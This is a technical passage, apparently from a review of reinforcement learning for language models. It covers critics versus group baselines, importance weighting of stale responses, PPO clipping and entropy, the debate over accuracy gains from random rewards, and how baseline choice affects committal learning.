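| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

On both tasks, PPO led with small batches, but its lead disappeared as the batches grew. With heavy bootstrapping, PPO ended up more than a point behind the other versions on mathematics, as expected if larger batches can't remove its bias. With light bootstrapping, it tied with GRPO.

Results also varied less between random seeds with larger batches. In mathematics, the standard error across three seeds was between 0.5 and 1.2 points with 4 responses per batch, and at most 0.2 with 4,096. Noisier gradients apparently made a run's outcome less predictable, though three seeds give only a rough estimate. Every run had the same number of updates, so small-batch runs also learned from far fewer responses. Longer training might have narrowed the differences.

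Critics were worth using mainly on small budgets. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per batch matched GRPO with 512 while using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Those figures exclude about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the terminal PPO runs shared, but PPO would still use fewer GPU-hours if all the pretraining were counted toward one run. With 2,048 responses per batch, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29% less computation.

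PPO's critic received information that GRPO lacked, namely the reference solution in mathematics and the hidden tests in the terminal tasks. This doesn't bias the gradient, because neither depends on the policy's choice of token. In mathematics, the solution made the critic a much better baseline but brought almost no gain in accuracy. The critic explained 97% of the variation in rewards at the last token with the solution and 53% without it, yet the average test scores of the resulting policies were within 0.3 points of each other. Wei and colleagues don't report the same comparison for the terminal tasks.

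The terminal results come from a single training seed, and their error bars show only the variation across repeated tests of the finished model. Wei and colleagues used one starting model for each task and didn't vary the critic's size. They measured $c$ and $\nu$ only in the control tasks, so the explanation is less certain for language models, where the optimizer rescales each part of the gradient and updates partly use responses from older versions of the policy.

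None of these runs used a reward model trained on preferences. If the noise scale is low for short chat responses, the cosine formula would explain why Ahmadian and colleagues got their best results without bootstrapping, because bootstrapping would remove little noise and its bias would matter more. Testing that explanation would require measuring $c$ and $\nu$ during preference training. Longer conversations or tasks graded by a preference model could have a much higher noise scale, which might make a critic useful again.

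## Reused samples, clipping and tests with random rewards

The estimators described so far assume that the current policy generated every response in the batch, but training often uses responses from a slightly older policy. Correcting for the difference between the two policies adds variance, and clipping, the usual way to limit that variance, adds bias. Several research groups have tried to isolate the effect of clipping by training models on random rewards, but their results conflict.

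### Why training uses old responses

Generating responses is slow, so developers often use each batch for several updates. In PPO and GRPO, they typically split the batch into minibatches and update the policy after each one. From the second minibatch on, the policy being updated differs from the one that generated the responses.

Response lengths vary widely, so in ordinary training the processors that finish early sit idle until the longest response is done. Asynchronous training avoids this wait by generating new responses while the optimizer works, but a response may then come from a policy many updates old. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, cite earlier systems that trained up to three times faster this way. They also note that some mismatch between the generating policy and the trained policy remains even without any delay, because the generation and training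 software compute slightly different probabilities.

### How the probability ratio corrects for age

Let $\mu$ be the policy that wrote a response and $\pi_\theta$ the current one. The correction multiplies each response's update by the ratio of its two probabilities:

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}, \qquad \sum_y \mu(y|x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}\,A\,s(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,A\,s(y)$$

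The old probability cancels, so the average is the same as it would be with fresh responses. Suppose the policy that generated the responses gave A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, and the current policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Each A then has a weight of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and each B has a weight of 0.2/0.1, or 2.

The correction removes the bias but can greatly increase the variance. The ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences compound. Suppose the average squared ratio of a token is 1.001 at every position, which means the ratio is typically within about 3% of 1. The average squared ratio of a response with $T$ tokens is $1.001^T$, which is 2.7 for 1,000 tokens and 148 for 5,000. The average ratio is still 1, so most long responses get a weight near zero and a few get a very large one.

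The *effective sample size* measures how many responses in a batch still matter:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If seven responses have a weight of 1 and an eighth has a weight of 13, the effective sample size is 2.3. The gradient is then about as noisy as one computed from two or three fresh responses, provided the weights and gradients are only weakly related.

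### Controlling the variance of old responses

Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on mathematics with responses up to 10 updates old. They capped each response's ratio at 8, which had delayed collapse longer than other ways of capping or discarding large ratios. The effective sample size still fell, then the current policy moved abruptly away from the policy generating the responses, and accuracy dropped.

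Their method, VCPO, keeps the cap and adds two controls. The first shrinks the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the effective sample size, relative to its level with fresh responses. If the effective sample size falls to a quarter of that level, the learning rate halves. The second is a baseline that minimizes the variance of the weighted gradient:

$$b^* = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|s_i\|^2 R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|s_i\|^2}$$

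This is the earlier optimal baseline with squared ratios added to the weights. The software avoids a second backward pass by keeping two running sums, one of the score functions multiplied by the rewards and one of the score functions alone, and combining them after computing the baseline. This makes each step 19% slower, whereas the direct method doubles backpropagation time.

| Test | Starting accuracy | Fresh responses | VCPO | Maximum age with VCPO | GPU-hours, fresh and VCPO |
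|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 1.6% | 38.4% | 41.9% | 10 updates | 143 and 90 |
| MATH-500 | 40.2% | 72.0% | 71.6% | 10 updates | 134 and 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 5.3% | 26.7% | 27.8% | 2 updates | 420 and 169 |

Training remained stable even with responses 128 updates old. In a separate test on grade-school mathematics, most other methods collapsed with responses up to 12 updates old. The optimal token baseline, which was designed for fresh responses, did not reliably prevent collapse.

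Effective sample size fell before each collapse, which suggests that variance was the cause, but the fall could also have resulted from a policy that was already changing too fast. A smaller learning rate slows such a policy whatever the variance. The baseline is better evidence about the cause because it mainly changes the noise, and Huang and colleagues found that it also made training more robust. All of these tasks had verifiable rewards.

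### What clipping does to an update

PPO avoids the huge products by using a separate ratio $r_t$ for each token, which is the token's current probability divided by its probability when sampled. This ignores changes in the probability of the tokens before it, so it already adds some bias. PPO then clips the objective for each token:

$$\min\big(r_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

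The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. A common $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, which sets the limits at 0.8 and 1.2. If a token has an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 1.3, the unclipped and clipped terms are 1.3 and 1.2. The minimum is the constant 1.2, which has no gradient, so it doesn't push the token's probability higher. If the advantage is −1 and the ratio is still 1.3, the terms are −1.3 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.3, which still depends on the ratio, so the update pushes the probability down.

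| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Pushes up | Pushes up | No push |
| Negative | No push | Pushes down | Pushes down |

Clipping therefore stops an update from moving a token's probability further once it has moved far enough, but still allows the update to move it back. Clipping doesn't strictly cap the change, because updates to other tokens can still move the probability past the limit. It also has no effect on the first update after sampling, when every ratio is 1.

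The limits are relative, so they allow larger absolute changes to likely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while one at 0.01 can gain only 0.002. The same holds for decreases, so this alone doesn't favor likely tokens. But clipping never limits increases for a token that starts above 0.83, because a ratio of 1.2 would require a probability above 1.

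In the A/B example, clipping mostly affects B. B reaches its upper limit when its probability rises from 0.10 to 0.12, while A has only fallen from 0.90 to 0.88. The logit has to change by 0.20 for B to reach that limit, but by 0.25 for B to reach its lower limit of 0.08. If chance pushes the logit equally in both directions, clipping cancels pushes toward B more often than pushes away from it, so B tends to become less likely.

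### Random rewards as a test

Random rewards make it possible to look for such a bias in a language model. If a coin flip decides the reward, the reward is independent of the response, and the true gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[R\,s] = \mathbb{E}[R]\,\mathbb{E}[s] = 0$$

When rewards are assigned at random, every policy has the same expected reward. Individual batches still produce nonzero gradients, so a single run can drift, but a consistent change across many runs must come from the update rule or the noise. GRPO's normalization can't bias the average gradient because the advantages remain independent of the responses and average to zero. If the policy trains on each response only once, clipping is the most likely cause of a consistent change.

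In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DeepScaleR problem set. Random rewards of 1 or 0 raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Reward probabilities from 0.001 to 0.7 all brought gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

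Training also changed how the model solved problems. Before training, 65% of its responses contained Python code, which it could not run. These responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Under random rewards, the share with code rose to as much as 95.6%. Shao and colleagues then made the untrained model begin each response with a sentence about using Python, and its accuracy rose to 64.4%. The same sentence made the Llama and OLMo models less accurate. Training on correct answers also increased the use of code at first, but code use later fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language.

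Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping strengthens habits the model already has. To test this, they removed clipping in three ways, two of which allowed only one update per batch so that every ratio stayed at 1. None of these runs reproduced the steady rise in accuracy and use of code over 650 steps. But with other random seeds, runs without clipping could gain or lose accuracy by chance. In the first version of the paper, they left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of the 2026 revision, they give clipping bias as the explanation.

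Also in 2025, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms on the same model, using random rewards and problems from the MATH dataset. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and with REBEL, a method that fits differences in log-probability to differences in reward, but changed considerably with PPO and GRPO. GRPO raised accuracy under one seed and lowered it under another, which looks more like noise than a consistent bias toward better answers. Their clearest evidence of bias came from a test without a language model, where GRPO favored whichever of two equally good actions was more likely at the start and plain REINFORCE did not.

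### Memorized problems and unfamiliar prompts

Strengthening a model's existing behavior raises accuracy only if that behavior produces correct answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argued that Qwen had memorized many of the test problems. They gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem.

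Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic expressions that it could not have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. The researchers concluded that contamination, meaning test problems in the training data, explained the earlier gains.

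They also found that the starting accuracy was misleadingly low because it was measured with the chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message. The model scored much better without the template, and much of the apparent gain from training only brought it back to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that in papers reporting such gains, the trained model should at least beat the original model when the original has a few worked examples in its prompt.

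Memorization may explain why Qwen had good answers available, but not why random rewards would move it toward them. The arithmetic test removed the memorized answers but also changed the kind of problem. A model may fail to improve there because its usual methods for long calculations are less reliable.

### How clipping changes entropy

Clipping could act more generally by changing how widely the policy spreads its probability. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of the lower and upper clipping limits in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. At most positions in a response, one token has nearly all the probability. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on grade-school mathematics, the top token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and 92% after 360 steps.

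The probability ratio of a token that is already likely can barely rise, so the tokens that reach the clipping limits are mostly rare ones. The upper limit lowers entropy by stopping rare tokens from gaining more probability, while the lower limit raises entropy by stopping them from losing more. Park and colleagues found that entropy stayed roughly constant in a randomly initialized model, where all tokens are about equally likely.

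In Qwen, Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards and both clipping limits at 0.2, the upper limit had the stronger effect and entropy fell. But Shao and colleagues had found large accuracy gains mainly in Qwen, so lower entropy is not enough to raise accuracy.

Park and colleagues also tested the clipping limits with correct rewards and the widely used AdamW optimizer. They made one update to a model, copied its complete state, and varied only the clipping in the next update. The lower limit alone raised entropy by 0.0005, and the upper limit alone lowered it by 0.0016. These changes are tiny, but they could add up over the hundreds of updates in a training run.

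Full training runs showed a larger effect on the variety of solutions. Park and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with correct rewards, using three seeds for each setting. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Clipping | Average accuracy | At least one correct answer in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| Upper limit only | 35.6% | 50.2% |
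| Lower limit only | 38.2% | 58.5% |

Removing the upper limit hardly changed average accuracy but let the model solve more problems in at least one of 32 attempts. The two scores compared each had a standard deviation of about 2.7 points across seeds, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The gain still fits the prediction that the upper limit makes a model's responses more alike.

### Gains without clipping

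Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated Shao and colleagues' random-reward experiment with the same model and training problems, and got nearly the opposite result. Runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping could decline. Clipping lowered entropy, as Park and colleagues had found, and entropy rose without it. Since accuracy could improve with or without clipping, Chen and colleagues concluded that neither clipping nor lower entropy explained the gains.

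They also calculated that clipping was too weak to matter. It affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The training runs are better evidence than this ratio, which only compares typical sizes. Under random rewards, the unclipped part averages to zero, but the correction may not. If a correction one seventeenth as large always had the same sign, its sum would match the accumulated noise from the unclipped part after about 300 independent samples.

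The rise in entropy without clipping shows that noise can have a systematic effect even when the average gradient is zero. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a choice between two options, small random updates tend to lower entropy if the more likely option has a probability below about 0.82 and raise it if the probability is higher. The effect grows with the square of the step size, so it nearly disappears when steps are very small.

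Gains also appeared outside the Qwen-Math family. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training without clipping. Around step 150, its gradients exploded and its accuracy fell sharply. The model also improved with clipping. Contamination is still possible, because Chen and colleagues report that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 showed signs of it on MATH-500. But the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have been contaminated, gained less.

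Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less harm. In a group of $G$ responses with $n_c$ correct ones, they define the damage as the total advantage that the correct responses would get from accurate rewards minus what they get from random ones. Its average is

$$\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

With 16 responses, this is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. The formula helps explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models, but not why it should rise, because under random rewards the correct responses' total advantage averages to zero however many there are. The only harm from random rewards is the loss of the learning signal that accurate rewards would have given.

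### Replications in 2026

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B using 100 mathematics prompts. When they instead used 10,000 varied prompts from real conversations, the model barely improved on MATH and got worse on AMC, another mathematics test. They attribute the difference to the range of topics, but training on the smaller set also repeated each prompt far more often.

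They also trained OLMo 3 models. When they trained on varied prompts, entropy rose, and one model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions collapsed at around step 400. When they trained on 100 mathematics prompts, entropy fell slightly, as it had with Qwen, but the policy put more probability on wrong answers. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics dropped from 86% to about 32%, while general knowledge fell only from about 65% to 62%.

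Clay and colleagues suggest that likely responses benefit because the policy samples them more often, so they earn more rewards by chance. Shao and colleagues had already countered a similar argument by pointing out that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so responses sampled more often also receive more penalties by chance.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used more seeds than most of the earlier studies. It used random rewards to train versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model saved at different points in its original training, then tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. One version started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, mostly because of four runs that ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions saved during the later stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points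 to that 26.8-point gain, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. Memorized answers can't easily explain gains on new problems, although the model had probably been trained on similar ones.

Mao and colleagues also trained two versions of the model on exactly the same responses with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of responses:

| Who wrote the responses | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version |
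|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later version gained more from either set, so the number of correct responses that happened to earn a reward can't fully explain the gains. The starting weights also affect what an update does. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. The best of many runs exaggerates the typical effect, but the contrast suggests that training can make the model use a general approach to mathematics more often without teaching it any particular answer.

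### Where the dispute stands

These experiments leave little doubt that random rewards can raise accuracy in some models, and that the result depends on the starting model and the prompts. Park and Chen both found that clipping with both limits at 0.2 lowers entropy. It is still unclear whether clipping causes the gains in accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

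Differences between seeds make the disagreement hard to resolve. Both Shao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues saw runs with the same settings end at quite different accuracies, and only half the runs behind Mao and colleagues' largest average gain improved greatly. Comparing a few runs with clipping to a few without can easily lead to the wrong conclusion. A better test would use dozens of seeds for each setting, the same prompts throughout, new test problems, and a starting score measured with the best available prompt.

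None of these experiments used a reward model trained on human preferences. Clipping works the same way with any reward, so its effect on entropy should also appear in preference fine-tuning if updates are large enough to reach the clipping limits. It could matter most on prompts where the reward model can barely distinguish the responses, since their advantages would be close to random. On these prompts, clipping could make the policy's usual phrasing more common even if labelers had no preference for it. The effect may be small for short chat responses, since clipping mattered little in Ahmadian and colleagues' preference experiments.

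## How a baseline changes the course of learning at equal variance

Researchers usually choose among unbiased baselines by how much variance each one removes. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) compared baselines that leave exactly the same variance. In small test problems, training still took different courses depending on the baseline, and sometimes settled on a different action. Two estimators with the same average and variance can therefore train differently, because other properties of the noise also matter.

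### Mirrored errors

Since variance is a parabola centered on the optimal baseline $b^*$, the baselines $b^* + \epsilon$ and $b^* - \epsilon$ give the same variance. In the original A/B example, with rewards of 9 and 8, $b^*$ is 8.1. With $\epsilon = 2$:

| Baseline | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Gradient from A | Gradient from B | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | +2.9 | +1.9 | +0.29 | −1.71 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
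| 10.1 | −1.1 | −2.1 | −0.11 | +1.89 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

The two baselines produce errors of equal size and opposite sign. Relative to the true gradient of 0.09, the low baseline's estimate is off by +0.20 or −1.80, and the high baseline's by −0.20 or +1.80.

With the low baseline, both advantages are positive, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whichever response it sampled. Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behavior. At a step size of 0.5, sampling B once raises its probability from 10% to 21%. With the high baseline, both advantages are negative, so each sampled response becomes less likely, and sampling B once lowers its probability from 10% to 4%. This *non-committal* behavior makes it harder for a run of chance samples to reinforce itself, but it also makes a rare good response even less likely after it is sampled.

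### Bandits and gridworlds

In a bandit problem, the policy repeatedly chooses from the same set of actions, called arms, and gets the chosen arm's reward. The main bandit in Chung and colleagues' experiments has three arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy starts with a 0.6% chance of picking the best arm, 12% for the second and 88% for the worst.

They trained it with the *natural policy gradient*, which rescales the ordinary gradient so that step sizes reflect changes in the policy's probabilities instead of its parameters. With one logit per arm and a step size of $\alpha$, picking arm $a$ changes its logit by

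$$\alpha\,\frac{r(a) - b}{\pi(a)}$$

so picking a rare arm causes a large update.

With a baseline of $b^* - 0.5$, where $b^*$ is the baseline that minimizes variance, the policy quickly put almost all its probability on one arm, and in many of 40 runs it was the wrong arm. With $b^* + 0.5$, the runs reliably reached the best arm. Some runs with $b^*$ itself also failed to reach it. Using the expected reward as the baseline worked every time but was much slower. The two shifted baselines give equal variance only at the same policy, and the runs soon reach different policies, so the comparison doesn't hold variance equal over a whole run.

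Suppose the policy now picks the best arm 10% of the time, the second 89% and the worst 1%. For the natural gradient, $b^*$ weights each arm's reward by $1/\pi(a)$, so the worst arm dominates the average and $b^*$ is only 0.10. The second arm then has an advantage of +0.60 and becomes more likely each time the policy picks it. If the baseline is instead the expected reward, 0.723, the second arm has an advantage of −0.02.

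Chung and colleagues prove that in this bandit, a policy trained with the minimum-variance baseline has a positive probability of settling on a worse arm. With any baseline between the two highest rewards, such as 0.85, the policy reaches the best arm with probability 1 despite the higher variance. Only the best arm then has a positive advantage, so every update favors it, whichever arm the policy picked. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing the two highest rewards, so the result is more useful for explaining causes than as a practical method.

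The baseline's distance from $b^*$ also matters. In a two-armed bandit with rewards of 1 and 0, natural policy gradient can converge to the worse arm if the baseline is more than 1 below $b^*$. If the baseline is within 1 of $b^*$, it converges to the better arm. If the baseline is 1 or more above $b^*$, the policy comes arbitrarily close to always picking the better arm, but Chung and colleagues could not prove that it stays there.

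They blame the feedback between updates and sampling, and show that having a separate policy choose the arms breaks it. If that policy keeps giving each arm enough probability, updates corrected by the probability ratio converge to the best arm with any bounded baseline.

The effect also appeared in a multi-step task. An agent started in one room of a four-room grid, with goals worth 0.6 and 0.3 in the neighboring rooms and 1 in the farthest. Under the natural gradient, lower baselines reduced entropy faster and often led to worse policies. With the baseline set 1 below $b^*$, the agent eventually could not reach any goal in time. With higher baselines, it earned more reward, but its policy did not fully converge.

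The baseline had less effect with the ordinary gradient. With two arms, the ordinary gradient converges to the better one whatever the baseline, although a low baseline can leave it stuck for a long time. In the four rooms, shifting the baseline up or down by the same amount made little difference. When Chung and colleagues scaled the shifts to match the typical advantage, policies trained with higher baselines kept more entropy but earned lower rewards.

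### How fast a policy can safely commit

Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, work with a measure of committal behavior. Imagine that the policy happens to pick action $a$ at every step from the start. The *committal rate* describes how quickly the probability left for all other actions disappears:

$$\kappa = \sup\big\{k \ge 0 : t^{k}\,[1-\pi_t(a)] \text{ stays bounded as } t \to \infty\big\}$$

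A rate of 1 means that the remaining probability shrinks like $1/t$, and a rate of 2 means that it shrinks like $1/t^2$.

The critical rate is 1. Suppose a better action has a probability of 1/10, then 1/11, then 1/12, as the policy keeps picking $a$. The chance of missing it $n$ times in a row is

$$\frac{9}{10}\times\frac{10}{11}\times\cdots\times\frac{8+n}{9+n} = \frac{9}{9+n}$$

which goes to zero, so the policy eventually tries the better action. If its probability instead halves at every step, starting from 1/10, the chance of never trying it is about 81%.

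Without a baseline, and with positive rewards, the natural gradient raises the logit of $a$ by at least a fixed amount each time $a$ is sampled. The remaining probability falls exponentially, so the committal rate is infinite. With the value function as the baseline, the advantage of $a$ shrinks as the policy becomes more certain, because the expected reward approaches the reward of $a$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the remaining probability is $x$, the advantage is at most $x$. Each step reduces $x$ by at most about $\alpha x^2$, so $x$ can't fall faster than about $1/(\alpha t)$, and the committal rate is exactly 1.

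Mei and colleagues prove that with this baseline, the natural policy gradient converges to the best action with probability 1. On average, the gap between the policy's expected reward and the best action's shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The theorem assumes a separate logit for every action, bounded rewards, one action strictly better than the rest, and the exact expected reward as the baseline. When rewards are noisy, the step size must also follow a formula that uses the sampled action's true average reward. A version for multi-step tasks requires exact expected rewards for every action and a starting distribution that covers every state.

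Convergence can still take a very long time. In a simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the policy initially chose an action with a mean reward of 0.95 88% of the time, although the best action had a mean reward of 0.97. It took about 8 million updates to shift away from that action.

Mei and colleagues attribute the baseline's benefit to slower commitment rather than lower variance, because the natural gradient's variance has no upper limit with or without the baseline. In the A/B example, subtracting the expected reward still cuts this variance from about 81,000 to about 1,000 when A's probability has fallen to 0.1%. But at a probability of 0.0001%, both figures are a thousand times larger, so a proof that relies on bounded variance fails with or without the baseline.

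### Why the effect may be smaller in language models

The effect should be weaker in language model training than in these tests. Chung and colleagues found that it was strongest when the policy started with a high probability of choosing badly, and that it faded with small learning rates. A pretrained policy usually starts out giving reasonable responses, and each update averages over many samples.

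A Taylor expansion of the expected effect of one update shows why smaller steps reduce the difference between the baselines 6.1 and 10.1. The average gradient contributes in proportion to the step size, the variance in proportion to its square, and the asymmetry of the noise in proportion to its cube. Of these three, only the asymmetry differs between the two baselines. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps leaves the total effect of the average gradient about the same, halves the effect of the variance, and quarters the effect of the asymmetry. In a model with many weights, two baselines with the same total variance can also distribute it differently among the weights, so some of the difference between them could shrink more slowly as the steps get smaller.

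Common baselines also avoid the extreme cases. A group average is close to the expected reward, so it can't make every response in a group more likely at once. A moving average of past rewards is riskier because it lags behind when rewards rise during training, and a baseline that is too low is committal. Without a baseline, training reinforces every sampled response if the reward model's scores are all positive and discourages every one if they are all negative, even though the level of those scores is arbitrary.

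However, the proofs don't cover networks that share weights across all responses, and a guarantee of eventual convergence is of little use for a run of a few hundred updates.

### Rewarding successes or penalizing failures

Many recent experiments give correct and incorrect responses different weights, which is closely related to shifting the baseline. Suppose every correct response has an advantage of $+u$ and every wrong one $-v$. If the success rate is $p$ and the policy trains only on fresh responses, the average gradient is

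$$u\,\nabla_\theta p - v\,\nabla_\theta(1-p) = (u+v)\,\nabla_\theta p$$

Weighting successes by $u$ and failures by $-v$ is the same as using rewards of 1 and 0 with a baseline of $v/(u+v)$ and multiplying the result by $u+v$. Learning only from successes corresponds to a baseline of 0, and learning only from failures to a baseline of 1. Both have the same average gradient, but learning only from successes should be more committal.

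Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested these two extremes on science questions in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, generating fresh responses for every update. As expected from the equal average gradients, both reached about the same single-attempt accuracy as standard GRPO, whether the training set had 8 questions or 1,024.

The baseline can affect the variety of solutions a model produces. Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that learning only from successes quickly raised single-attempt accuracy but reduced the chance of at least one correct answer in many attempts. Learning only from failures preserved that chance. They then combined the two and gave successes a tenth of the weight of failures, which corresponds to a baseline of 0.91. On the MATH benchmark, this matched PPO's single-attempt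 accuracy of 76.6% and gave the best results of the methods compared for up to 64 attempts.

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports a similar trade-off after multiplying the advantages of either correct or wrong responses by factors from 0.2 to 5. More weight on successes raised the training reward faster and narrowed exploration, while more weight on failures had the opposite effects. *EAPO* (2026) extends the comparison to open-ended question answering, which is closer to ordinary preference fine-tuning. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did best when failures had five times the weight of successes, and its responses collapsed into a narrow range when successes had heavy weight.

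These results fit the committal account, but reweighting can change more than the baseline. With a group average as the baseline, a correct response has an advantage of $1-p$ and a wrong one has $-p$, where $p$ is the prompt's success rate. Multiplying the positive advantages by 5 scales the prompt's average gradient by $5-4p$, which is 4.6 at a success rate of 0.1 and 1.4 at 0.9. Multiplying the negative advantages by 5 instead swaps these two factors. The runs therefore differ in which prompts they emphasize and in their effective learning rates. Reused responses and clipping can add further differences.

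Higher entropy also doesn't guarantee more varied correct answers. *Don't Let Gains FADE* describes 7- and 32-billion-parameter models trained on competitive programming. Entropy collapsed with extra weight on successes, whereas extra weight on failures kept it high and improved accuracy quickly at first, but the reward and the chance of solving a problem in at least one of 100 attempts later declined. Up to 90% of the 7-billion-parameter model's weight change was in its output layer, mostly along a single direction. The paper attributes this to wrong answers differing so much that their gradients largely cancel, except for a part they all share. The later decline conflicts with the lasting benefit that Zhu and colleagues found, possibly because the task or length of training differed.

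Other methods control entropy by adjusting the advantages during training. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) report in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that controlling entropy this way, or by adapting the clipping limits, produced better final policies that could also keep learning in new environments.

Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026), in *One Offset, Two Directions*, came closer to changing the baseline alone. They had the policy propose four strategies for each mathematics problem and write eight responses with each. Then they moved each strategy's baseline 30% of the way from the overall average toward that strategy's own average, or the same distance away from it. The table gives average scores, in percent, on four competition benchmarks:

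| Baseline | Qwen3 8B, one attempt | Qwen3 8B, 16 attempts | OLMo 3 7B, one attempt | OLMo 3 7B, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without strategies | 23.5 | 52.0 | 31.2 | 57.5 |
| Overall average | 22.3 | 50.0 | 29.0 | 55.3 |
| Toward the strategy's average | 22.9 | 51.2 | 28.8 | 56.7 |
| Away from the strategy's average | 23.3 | 53.7 | 29.2 | 57.9 |

Moving the baseline away from a strategy's average lowers it for successful strategies, and the researchers argue that this steers the policy toward them. But with fresh samples, the effect of a shift shared by all responses to one strategy averages to almost zero, so any steering would have to come from noise, clipping or reused samples. Shifting the baseline in either direction also improved the 16-attempt scores, and larger shifts erased the gain for Qwen3. Differences this small could be variation between seeds, which was of similar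 size in Park and colleagues' clipping experiments.

### Old responses reverse the advice

The baseline has a different role when the policy trains on responses from an older policy $\mu$ without correcting for their age. The score function then no longer averages to zero, so lowering the baseline by an amount $\delta$ changes the average gradient by

$$\delta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

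This is the gradient for imitating the old policy's responses, as *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) points out. If the old policy gave A a probability of 0.9 and the current one gives it 0.8, lowering the baseline by 1 adds 0.1 to the gradient and pulls A back toward 0.9. A lower baseline therefore keeps the policy closer to the old one, whereas with fresh responses it makes the policy commit faster.

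Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the threshold for the baseline is the old policy's expected reward when the policy has one logit per response. With a baseline below this threshold, training on a fixed set of old responses converges to a policy that is at least as good as the old one and usually keeps many responses. At or above the threshold, the policy generally ends up with a single response, which may not be the best. In a simulation with 100 arms, the number of arms the policy still chose dropped suddenly to one when the baseline crossed the threshold.

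They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, with rewards of 1 and −1. The policy that generated responses was replaced only once every 250 updates. All seven runs with the group average as the baseline collapsed, while lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training more stable. This is an effect of bias, because the baseline changed the average gradient.

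## How sampling noise selects among equally rewarded behaviors

Several good behaviors often earn the same reward. Two valid solutions to a mathematics problem both earn 1, and a reward model may score formal and casual replies about equally. The objective favors neither behavior, yet training often produces a policy that strongly favors one. Part of that preference comes from the exact gradient, but random variation in the sampled responses can determine which behavior becomes dominant.

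### Two correct answers

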